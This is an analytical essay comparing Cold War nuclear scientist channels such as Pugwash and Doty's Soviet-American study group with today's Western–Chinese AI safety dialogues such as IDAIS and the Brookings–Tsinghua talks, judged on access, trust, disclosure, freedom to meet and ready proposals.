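# Do today's AI safety expert networks match the trust and access of Cold War scientist channels?

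## What a scientist channel does and how two of them can be compared

A *scientist channel* is a recurring unofficial meeting between technical experts from rival states, at which the experts' views can reach their governments. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met in private to talk about nuclear weapons, most famously at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The scientists had no power to negotiate, but some of what they discussed reached their leaders and later appeared in arms control agreements. Western and Chinese experts now hold comparable meetings about artificial intelligence. The question is whether today's channels, and the institutions around them, provide experts whom the other side believes and whom their own leaders will hear, as the Cold War channels did.

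The answer matters most after a *shock*, a sudden event or technical advance that makes leaders reconsider a risk. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy, observed that leaders do not always see how little they understand a complicated problem, and that it often takes a crisis to make them drop their habits and seek help. Experts can then explain the causes of the crisis, the likely results of each option and the links to other problems, help a government work out its interests, and draft policy. This work takes time, and R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a private US–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, pointed out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have little time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question. In the first weeks after a shock,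 then, leaders will probably rely on the people and ideas already available to them.

Scholars disagree about whether leaders turn to experts to learn or to win arguments. According to Haas, students of organisations expect an uncertain leader to defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, while students of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. On the second view, a scientist channel would do little more than supply justifications. But Haas allows that a shock can leave leaders unsure even of their political interests, and that experts called in for political cover may take policy in a direction the leaders had not intended.

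### Tracks and transfer

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks. *Track I* talks are between governments. The United States and China held their first on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024). *Track II* talks are between people who hold no office. The American diplomat Joseph Montville used the term in 1981. He hoped to persuade colleagues that unofficial dialogue deserved their attention, according to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (Jones, 2015). *Track 1.5* talks bring together outsiders and officials, who attend in a private capacity. A meeting in Beijing in August 2026 carried that label. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, among the participants.

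Jones doubts that any definition of Track II can cover every case, because people use the name both for meetings of private citizens far from official life and for meetings that serving officials attend. A single meeting can even be on different tracks for its two sides. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, as Soviet participants did at Pugwash. A meeting's participant list is therefore a better guide to its government ties than its label is.

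*Transfer* is the movement of an idea from an unofficial meeting into official policy or negotiation. John Burton, who ran some of the earliest workshops for adversaries in the 1960s, expected it to happen without planning, because the participants were close to decision makers and good solutions would be obvious. *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) recounts that within about a decade practitioners had concluded that they had to plan for it. One obstacle, which they came to call "re-entry," was that participants went home with a changed view of the adversary to people who had not shared the experience that changed it.

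According to a later review of the evidence by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, closeness to decision makers helps but is not decisive. David Capie, who studied dialogues in Southeast Asia, argues that transfer is most likely in times of change, when decision makers are searching for new ideas. Esra Cuhadar compared four Israeli–Palestinian processes and found that transfer to only one of the two parties hampers success, even when the participants are well connected. Most of this evidence comes from single case studies, many about conflicts between ethnic or religious communities. It suggests what to look for in a channel between great powers, but cannot be used to predict what such a channel will achieve.

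The kind of expert matters as well as the kind of meeting. Haas uses the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy aim. They need not live in different countries or hold formal meetings. Haas cites American and Soviet arms control experts as examples of national communities, and lists conferences among the ways ideas spread until a transnational community forms. A scientist channel can thus help build an epistemic community, or it can bring together people who never come to share its beliefs. Haas also notes that experts who agree may all be wrong, and that the distribution of power between states still affects how far governments follow them.

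### Access, trust and credibility at home

Discussions of "influential scientists" tend to conflate three things. *Access* is how directly and regularly a participant can get a message to decision-makers. *Trust* is how willing participants on one side are to rely on what those on the other side say when they cannot fully check it. *Credibility at home* is whether a participant's own government believes them and considers them loyal and competent.

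Trust and access are separate, as an invented case shows. Anna Reed, an American machine-learning researcher, has met the same three colleagues from Shanghai every year for eight years. They trust each other, so when one of them tells her over dinner that a model behaved dangerously in a test, she believes him, and he knows that she will not publish it. But Reed knows nobody in the White House, and her memo to an agency sits unread. Then a former student joins the president's staff and gets her half an hour with the national security adviser. She has access for one afternoon, but the adviser has heard that a donor friendly to Beijing paid for her flights, and treats her warning as something China wanted Washington to hear.

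Pugwash had a version of Reed's last problem. It took a lot of money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought biased towards communism, and it seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. Guest and colleagues note that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the conferences for fear of political attack. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) report in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that some critics portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. In AI, the weak point may be access. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the researchers who join US–China dialogues and the specialists who brief congressional committees as working in largely separate professional worlds. If that is right, American researchers may be building trust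 abroad without a way to reach US policymakers.

More of one quality can also mean less of another. The political scientist Herman Kraft, whose work Fisher and colleagues summarise, described an "autonomy dilemma" in which participants close to officials gain privileged information and influence, but this closeness discourages critical thinking. Foreign colleagues may also trust these participants less, since they will wonder whether they are hearing an honest technical opinion or an instruction. Overrating a colleague's access does harm too. When a laboratory acts against the views its own scientist expressed at a meeting, the others may suspect bad faith unless they already knew how little say the scientist had. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to make the limits of each participant's influence clear from the start.

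Trust between participants differs from trust between their governments. Edelman describes the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing as based on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. A channel can work under those conditions, but its participants then have to build some of the confidence their governments lack by getting to know each other personally.

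### Five measures

Nobody can measure trust or credibility directly, so the comparison uses five things that leave some evidence. The standard for each is the Cold War channels at their best, because that is what people have in mind when they hold up Pugwash as a model.

Access depends largely on the number of steps between participant and leader. A scientist who advises the president in person is one step away. A scientist who writes to an official, who briefs a deputy, who briefs an adviser, who briefs the president, is four steps away, and the message can be lost at each step. To match the Cold War channels, a channel needs people on both sides who are one or two steps from their leader and can use the route repeatedly. The requirement covers both sides because of Cuhadar's finding about one-sided transfer.

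Continuity of membership is a rough sign of trust. Guest and colleagues explain that organisers must choose between bringing in new people, which creates more relationships, and convening the same people repeatedly, which creates stronger ones. Experience in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggests that patience is worthwhile. Ryan Hass, another American participant, describes meetings that seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden increases in what the group could do. AI safety networks would match the Cold War channels on this measure if a core of the same people, on both sides, kept meeting through changes of government and at least one serious crisis.

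Willingness to disclose is a stricter test, and a hard one to meet in AI. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, identify two fears that hold participants back. One is that they will spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output, makes the model easier to steer. This reduces some risks, but for the same reason it makes the model more useful to a rival. The other fear is that participants will reveal how capable their country's systems already are, and so show an adversary where to invest or attack. A channel matches the Cold War on this measure if its members tell each other unpublished technical facts about the risk, in enough detail for the other side to test them. This measure has a Western slant and may miss forms of trust that a Chinese participant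 would recognise. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, the two countries understand trust differently, and it is Western security thinking that expects rules, mechanisms and transparency to build trust step by step.

Freedom to meet covers anything that can stop a scientist from attending a meeting, from visas and secrecy rules to an employer's veto. Governments have long been suspicious of private go-betweens. In 1799, after a Dr Logan had gone to Paris privately to discuss Franco-American relations, the US Congress passed the Logan Act, which made it a crime for citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. To match the Cold War channels, the people with the relevant knowledge must be able to meet at regular intervals, including in years when relations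 are bad, but they need not be free to travel as they please.

The last measure is whether the channel has a *ready proposal*, meaning one specific enough, and familiar enough to both sides, for officials to take up within weeks. If Capie is right that leaders borrow ideas mainly in times of change, a proposal that experts start drafting after a shock will often come too late. A channel matches its Cold War counterparts on this measure if experts from both countries have worked through the details and objections before anything goes wrong. An agreed list of what each side would report after an accident, to whom and how fast, might qualify, but a joint statement that AI should remain under human control would not.

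Experts' credibility at home has no direct measure, but it shows in whether officials in their own government ask for their accounts of a meeting, let them go to the next one, or disown them.

### The channels under comparison

The Cold War channels considered here are the Pugwash conferences and the smaller American–Soviet groups that grew up beside them. The closest modern equivalent in form is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security has run longer, for about seven years as of 2026. It also shows that an expert channel need not be made up of scientists. In 2024, Xu and Sun found that most participants in Track II talks on AI were still foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical specialists or people from industry.

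Two other institutions belong in the comparison, although neither is strictly a scientist channel. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments, including China's, nominate its advisers. The network of AI safety institutes is a group of government testing bodies that began work in November 2024 without China and has since changed its name. Both institutions officially or semi-officially establish common facts and put technical people in touch with one another, which Cold War scientists had to do for themselves.

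### Limits of the comparison

States owned nuclear weapons, so a physicist who convinced a Cold War leader had convinced the person in command of them. AI, as Edelman remarks, is fundamentally a private-sector invention, with a good deal of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. A president convinced by an AI researcher must still persuade or compel several companies. Those companies also hold much of the sensitive knowledge, and Guest and Williams suggest that developers may be wary of letting employees attend dialogues in case they reveal what the firm has achieved. Counting the steps to a head of government therefore overstates what access can accomplish today.

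People also tend to remember the Cold War record through its successes. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article on an IDAIS meeting in Venice, Gardels begins with Pugwash and credits it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement that ended most nuclear tests above ground. The credit may be deserved, but there is less evidence for such claims than their frequency suggests. Kraft and colleagues point out that governments still classify many of the relevant papers, that several histories come from participants or people close to them, and that independent scholarship is scarce. They conclude that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly. When Haas reviewed research on scientists' effect on American policy more generally, it had found only slight and passing influence at best.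 A fair comparison has to count the Cold War proposals that failed, which fewer people have written about.

Outsiders can examine little of today's talks. Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers keep secret who said what and consider withholding participants' names. Edelman lists governments' "total deniability" about the outcome among the merits of Track II. Such arrangements help people speak frankly, but they also mean that an idea from the talks could enter a government's position without any public sign. Selective memory of the Cold War and secrecy about the present both bias the comparison in favour of the past. Claims that today's networks fall short are most convincing when they rest on public facts, such as who attends, how often they meet, what the law forbids and which texts exist.

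## Who took part in the Cold War channels and how the meetings ran

American and Soviet experts discussed nuclear weapons unofficially through four main channels. The Pugwash Conferences drew scientists from many countries and grew large. The Dartmouth Conference, which began in 1960, brought in writers, businesspeople and former officials. Paul Doty, a biochemist at Harvard, led a much smaller American–Soviet study group in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences held private talks with Soviet academicians. Several people took part in more than one channel.

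### The Pugwash Conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count eleven signatories, of whom only the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld was from the Eastern bloc. Russell had also sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a study based on Soviet archives, reports that Skobeltsyn asked for a meeting to edit the text, with the approval of the Communist Party leadership, but that Russell published it without him.

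The organisers planned to hold the first conference in India in January 1957 but dropped the plan during the Suez crisis. They then accepted Cyrus Eaton's offer to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. Eaton was a businessman whose politics later embarrassed the organisers. Twenty-two participants from ten countries attended the meeting in July.

People attended the Pugwash conferences as invited guests rather than members. In December 1957 Russell and Skobeltsyn formed a Continuing Committee with the British-based physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. The committee decided where to meet, what to discuss and whom to invite. It relied heavily on personal recommendations, and a scientist who attended one year could not count on an invitation the next. In 1958 the committee grew to nine, with three members each from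 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and from 1962 it also had members from elsewhere in Europe and from India. Kraft and Sachse argue that the famous informality of Pugwash was carefully managed, and that the committee and Rotblat, its secretary-general from 1959 to 1973, held most of the power.

At first, conferences took place once or twice a year. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one, and 223 participants from 47 countries came to the twentieth-anniversary meeting in Munich in 1977. The committee added working groups in 1961, and study groups and symposia later in the decade. *Pugwash Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that there were eventually eight to twelve meetings a year, most of them workshops on a specific issue, with 150 to 250 people at the annual conference.

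A typical conference lasted three to five days in a good hotel. Participants circulated papers beforehand and argued about them in plenary sessions. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged banquets, concerts and walks on the beach, where people could also talk outside the sessions. Participants agreed not to tell outsiders who had said what. From 1960 the leadership called its policy "private, but not secret". The conferences issued public statements, but the discussions stayed confidential.

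Money was a constant problem. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that after a news agency quoted Eaton in September 1960 on the next session of "his" conference, the three American members of the committee publicly distanced themselves from him. But they struggled to do without his support, since each national group owed the central committee a yearly contribution and the American group was chronically short of cash. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, reports that in 1967 a fund-raiser for the Americans asked Eaton for $10,000 towards a conference in Sweden. Bernard Feld, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicist responsible for financing the American group, worried that year about how much its solvency depended on the State Department's goodwill.

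### How each side chose its people

Soviet delegates never came to Pugwash as private individuals, although Rotblat maintained in 1962 that the scientists there were "representing nobody but ourselves". The Academy of Sciences, the state body that ran much of Soviet research, chose the delegates, and the Presidium of the Party's Central Committee, as the Politburo was then called, approved them. The delegation to the first conference consisted of three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially a translator, who monitored the meeting for the KGB.

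Delegates also received written directives. The directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, were twelve pages long and covered almost every argument that might come up. Lüscher quotes instructions to present the launch of Sputnik as proof that humanity had to choose between coexistence and nuclear war, and to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone so that civilian nuclear power would escape criticism. For the third conference, in Austria later that year, the Party wanted participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. After each trip, the delegation reported to the Academy and the Party.

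Such directives suggest that the Soviet scientists were only spokesmen. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf thought they always presented their government's position, but valued them for their closeness to power. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista challenged the cruder version of this view in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), after working in the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. In a later commentary for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, he acknowledged that newer research, including Lüscher's, gives a much richer picture of the Soviet group than he had been able to give.

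Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led most of the early Soviet delegations, shows how much freedom a loyal scientist could have. He was a vice-president of the Academy and had belonged to the Party since 1932. In 1959 the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard sent Khrushchev, through Topchiev, a paper that accepted a lasting balance of terror, although official Soviet policy was complete disarmament. Topchiev satisfied the Party by passing the paper to the Central Committee with a note condemning its cynicism. He also protected Szilard by advising against printing it in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attack it and so offend a participant in Pugwash.

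The delegations' reports need careful reading for the same reason. The public statement from the 1960 conference in Moscow described a cordial atmosphere, but the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and named Doty as one of those who provoked them. Soviet scientists had reason to report quarrels, to prove that they had followed their directives, and also some common ground, to justify another trip. It is much harder to establish what they told foreign colleagues in private, and Lüscher found little evidence about it.

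American participants came as individuals, and nobody told them what position to take. Many had worked on weapons or advised the government about them. Feld was a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. George Kistiakowsky had directed the project's explosives work and was President Eisenhower's science adviser in 1960, when he told Rabinowitch that he doubted the value of the conferences. He later attended one, as did the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. The organisers wanted such people, and notes of a committee meeting in June 1960 describe the ideal participants as sympathetic to Pugwash and "well in with government as well".

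Such people were scarce. When Rabinowitch surveyed American scientists, 13 of the 66 National Academy of Sciences members who replied opposed the meetings, some because they distrusted Soviet intentions and some because they doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. The Moscow conference was planned for April 1960, but Rotblat moved it to September because too few suitable Americans accepted to match the Soviet delegation in numbers and reputation. Several Americans then withdrew for fear of attacks at home during the presidential campaign, and he had to postpone it again until after the election. The Soviet selection system could fill a delegation with eminent scientists on demand, while the American side depended on each scientist's willingness to risk such attacks.

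Western governments took some part in the preparations. Before the Moscow conference, the British government asked John Cockcroft of the UK Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a strong and politically reliable team. By the mid-1960s, Rubinson found, the State Department was discreetly briefing American participants but sending no official representative, so that it could more easily disown the results. The Americans were free to ignore the advice, and after a 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, leading American members defended a statement that had criticised Washington's plan for a shared NATO nuclear force.

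### Why smaller groups grew up beside Pugwash

The proposal for a separate American–Soviet group came from inside Pugwash. At Lac Beauport in 1958, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen scientists from the two countries should discuss disarmament unofficially. Topchiev took the idea back to the Soviet Union, where he and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme put it to Khrushchev in June. The Party leadership agreed within the month. No meeting followed that year, but Szilard kept pressing for one. When the Moscow conference ended in 1960, some of the Americans stayed on for bilateral talks, which Lüscher counts as the first meeting of what became Doty's group.

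Pugwash's breadth and its public statements made a smaller forum attractive. Scientists from 25 countries had attended by 1962, and the programme widened to include biological weapons and, at Addis Ababa in 1966, science in developing countries. Participants also worked on wording public statements, which gave the Soviet delegates an audience for their directives. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller told the American organisers that they should confine polemics to a plenary session and keep them out of the working groups, where people discussed prepared papers and the exchanges were most productive. A few people from two countries, talking off the record, could spend all their time on that kind of discussion.

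The American half of Doty's group was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, part of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society. Its members usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. The American Academy's guide to the committee's papers, *RG XXI-B*, dates the first efforts to organise it to 1961 and 1962, under Richard Leghorn and then Donald Brennan. In 1963 Doty became chairman and the Ford Foundation began to fund the work. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who also took over the Soviet Pugwash group in 1964.

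Their first full session ran for two weeks in Cambridge in June 1964. Jeremy Stone, then a young arms control analyst, recalled in an interview that the group offered him a thousand dollars to present a paper because its members knew the subject mattered and had no paper on it (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, 1995). He described the gathering as "a kind of bilateral Pugwash movement". At least seven more American–Soviet sessions followed by August 1975, most lasting one to four days. The Americans met among themselves far more often, in some years about once a month, to plan agendas and hear reports from members who had been abroad.

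The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists seven Americans at the session of 28–30 December. Three of them, Doty, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner and the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Long was still a member. A fourth, Henry Kissinger, was a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet side had ten participants, most of them senior academicians, and nine observers, including a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff, a deputy chairman of the commission that ran the arms industry and a KGB colonel. Judging by the guest list, the meeting was close to Track II for the Americans and plainly Track 1.5 for the Soviets.

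Both governments appear to have been involved before the Moscow meeting. Doty (1967) told the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the Soviet premier had reportedly cleared the plan. The American travellers discussed the visit with officials from the State Department and the arms control agency on 5 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Most of the group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviets to official talks. In Moscow the Americans dropped their draft agenda and accepted one the Soviets proposed. According to the National Security Archive's copy of the record, the two sides discussed strategic weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, Vietnam and relations between their countries. The record ends with a list of questions for further study.

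The small group worked alongside Pugwash. After 1966 Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash more easily, so for a few years Doty's committee left much of the American–Soviet dialogue to the larger conferences and organised meetings with Indian experts. In October 1969 it held a bilateral session in Moscow the day after a Pugwash conference closed at Sochi. The large conference gave participants an accepted reason to travel and a place to find new people, whom they could then talk with more closely in a small meeting.

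Natural scientists were a minority of the participants in the Dartmouth Conference. Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, founded it as a private meeting of prominent citizens and named it after the New Hampshire college where it first met in the autumn of 1960. The Ford Foundation supported it at the start, and the Ohio-based Kettering Foundation later became its main American sponsor. The Soviet Peace Committee, an official body, assembled the early Soviet delegations. Georgi Arbatov's institute for the study of the United States later took a leading part, and Arbatov sat in on Doty's 1967 session. The full conference met irregularly, with a gap from 1964 to 1969, and later added smaller task forces on subjects such as arms control.

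Doty's Ford grant expired after the 1975 meeting. A regular small channel between scientists returned in June 1981, when the National Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control began meeting a group from the Soviet Academy, according to an article in Physics Today. Marvin Goldberger, a physicist and university president, led the American side. The American participants now had a standing institution behind them, as the Soviets always had. The discussions were private and could be specific. In early 1983 the physicist Richard Garwin, who worked for IBM, discussed a possible ban on anti-satellite weapons with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov.

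### What repeated meetings built

Rabinowitch attended all but one of the 22 Pugwash conferences held in his lifetime and, as a native Russian speaker, often interpreted for the Soviet scientists. Doty and Wiesner went to Moscow for Pugwash in 1960 and again for the bilateral session in 1967. Both times they met Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist who headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. The physicist Moisei Markov was one of four Soviet delegates who came to London in August 1955 to discuss Russell's manifesto. Twenty years later he organised the Soviet side of the last meeting of Doty's group. Even Pavlichenko was still visiting the Americans in 1968.

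Over that time, participants learned what their counterparts could and could not do. At a crisis meeting of the Pugwash committee in London in September 1960, Wiesner had to explain to Topchiev why Americans were afraid to be seen in Moscow before an election. Topchiev's assurances that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard only made the Americans more anxious. Topchiev was bewildered but accepted strict limits on publicity, because the Soviets wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington. Americans also made allowances. In 1967 a State Department official complained about a one-sided conference statement but recognised that the American participants saw it as "bacon" for the Soviets to take home.

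The relationships survived political setbacks. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Topchiev sent Rabinowitch an indignant letter and copied it to the rest of the committee. Rabinowitch promptly replied that he and his colleagues were very unhappy about the setback, and both men kept preparing the next conference. Kraft and Sachse report that Rotblat and Rabinowitch became close to Topchiev, which they attribute partly to shared background. Most of the founders were of similar age and had made their careers in physics during the 1930s, and all had lived through the Second World War. Very few were women. The group's closeness also made it less tolerant of people who would not keep to its discreet style. Russell, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling all became less involved in the early 1960s after the committee came to find them troublesome.

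We know less about how much these people trusted each other than about how often they met, and the committee's minutes are too brief to settle the question. Kraft and Sachse write that trust and mistrust coexisted, and that national quarrels were constant in the discussions. But the contacts were strong enough for practical business. Doty and Millionshchikov arranged sessions by cable for most of a decade, and Millionshchikov visited Cambridge in 1965 and the United States again in 1969. His death in May 1973 delayed that year's meeting until the following February.

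The channel continued after his death partly because the Soviet side tied it to offices as well as to individuals. Velikhov succeeded Millionshchikov as the Academy's vice-president for applied physics and mathematics. He also succeeded the physicist Lev Artsimovich, another participant in the 1967 talks, as head of the Soviet fusion programme. Both predecessors had spent years talking to Americans. On the American side the link was personal. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, Garwin recalled that he had gone to Moscow with Doty's group before he met Velikhov through the National Academy.

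In 1983, after President Reagan announced his missile defence plan, Velikhov became chairman of a new committee of Soviet scientists opposed to the nuclear threat. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, whose chairman at the time describes the letter in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. The committee reminded the Americans that US physicists had helped persuade senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds.

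## Who takes part in today's AI dialogues and how the meetings run

China and the West have about a dozen channels for AI, compared with the four main ones that American and Soviet experts had. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts twelve Track II dialogues, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, which the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote shortly before the September 2026 summit. A column on Jewish World Review from the same month also gives a dozen since 2023, but includes Track 1.5 talks. Both figures presumably refer to series of talks rather than single meetings, since the two best-known series alone had met nineteen times by April 2026.

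The number of AI dialogues has grown quickly. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI since 2022. Only two focused on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Concordia is itself involved, since its founder, Brian Tse, signed the statement from one of the scientists' meetings in 2025.

### The scientists' dialogue

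IDAIS is the closest counterpart to Pugwash. It first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its conveners were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

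FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised the first meeting together with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The staff behind the dialogues became the Safe AI Forum, led by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. Heide had just co-written the guide to safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues, so the series began with someone who had studied how earlier dialogues worked. The Forum operated inside FAR.AI until 2025, when it became an independent non-profit. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined its board, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

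IDAIS has met five times, at intervals of five to ten months. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was a partner for the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The third took place in Venice that September with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the fourth in Shanghai in July 2025 with two local research institutes. Bengio joined the Shanghai meeting remotely, according to Gu's report for a Chinese news site, *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025). The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). All four conveners attended. None of the five meetings has been in the United States, whereas Doty's group held its first full session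 in Massachusetts.

The meetings last two to four days and tend to end with the scientists meeting policymakers. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement of "red lines" that AI development should not cross. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice, the first day covered early-warning thresholds, safety institutes and verification. Policymakers joined on the second day, along with Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The Shanghai meeting also ended with visits to Chinese officials and technology executives, according to the series' own website, International Dialogues on AI Safety.

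Like Pugwash, IDAIS issues public statements, and every meeting so far has produced one with a list of signatories. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, joined several other AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR for *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that will become public. IDAIS has accepted less candor in return for texts that its members can hand to officials.

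Foundations fund the Safe AI Forum. Good Ventures, which works with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records two grants to it totalling $1,167,513. Under the heading *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the Packard Foundation lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, so it has no obvious financial obligation to the firms it discusses. It also has no conspicuous patron like Cyrus Eaton. But each Packard grant lasts only twelve months, and the second was half the size of the first.

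### Security specialists

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is older than IDAIS and meets more often. It began in October 2019 with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, and has continued through a pandemic and two changes of US president, according to China Focus. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the Chinese side. CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. They tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control" of an AI system, and discussed the misuse of AI by non-state groups and its effects on nuclear and biological security.

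Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two of the American participants, say in a Brookings podcast that they used to work in government. The group does not issue a statement after each round, but in August 2024 it published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026. A glossary is easier to agree on than a list of red lines because it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

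CISS also runs a European version with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The two held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 and then published a summary, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2026). A fifth round followed.

More is public about how participants work in a smaller American–Chinese dialogue on military AI. Two of its American members described it to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, on condition that the article appear only after their May 2024 meeting in Thailand. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who did not want to be named. Their series of meetings began covering AI in about 2018.

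In one exercise, participants imagined that a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" had killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a fault in its algorithm. They soon saw that Blue-Land would assume an attack, and that Green-Land could not prove otherwise unless it had documented the weapon's safety beforehand. The former official thought this exercise persuaded the Chinese side to move from general principles to details such as testing. In another session, on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the loss was one dead American. The former official was unsure whether this was a joke. If the speaker was indeed an official, the Chinese side of this Track II meeting included someone in office, as the Soviet side of Doty's meetings did.

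The American participants also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on them, as Vladimir Pavlichenko had done at Pugwash. The former official did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the Americans' points back to China faster.

### Trade, technology policy and visiting experts

Other dialogues treat AI as one subject among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, a year after the seventh. Former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors, AI and wireless networks off the record. They then published joint recommendations, with the delegates' names, in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus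 Agreement* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs an economics dialogue that also covers AI.

The Track 1.5 dialogue that includes the Asia Society held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex, the agenda ranged from political trust to trade and technology, with AI as one possible area of cooperation. Government agencies take part in this dialogue, unlike in most of the scientists' meetings, but AI is only one of several topics.

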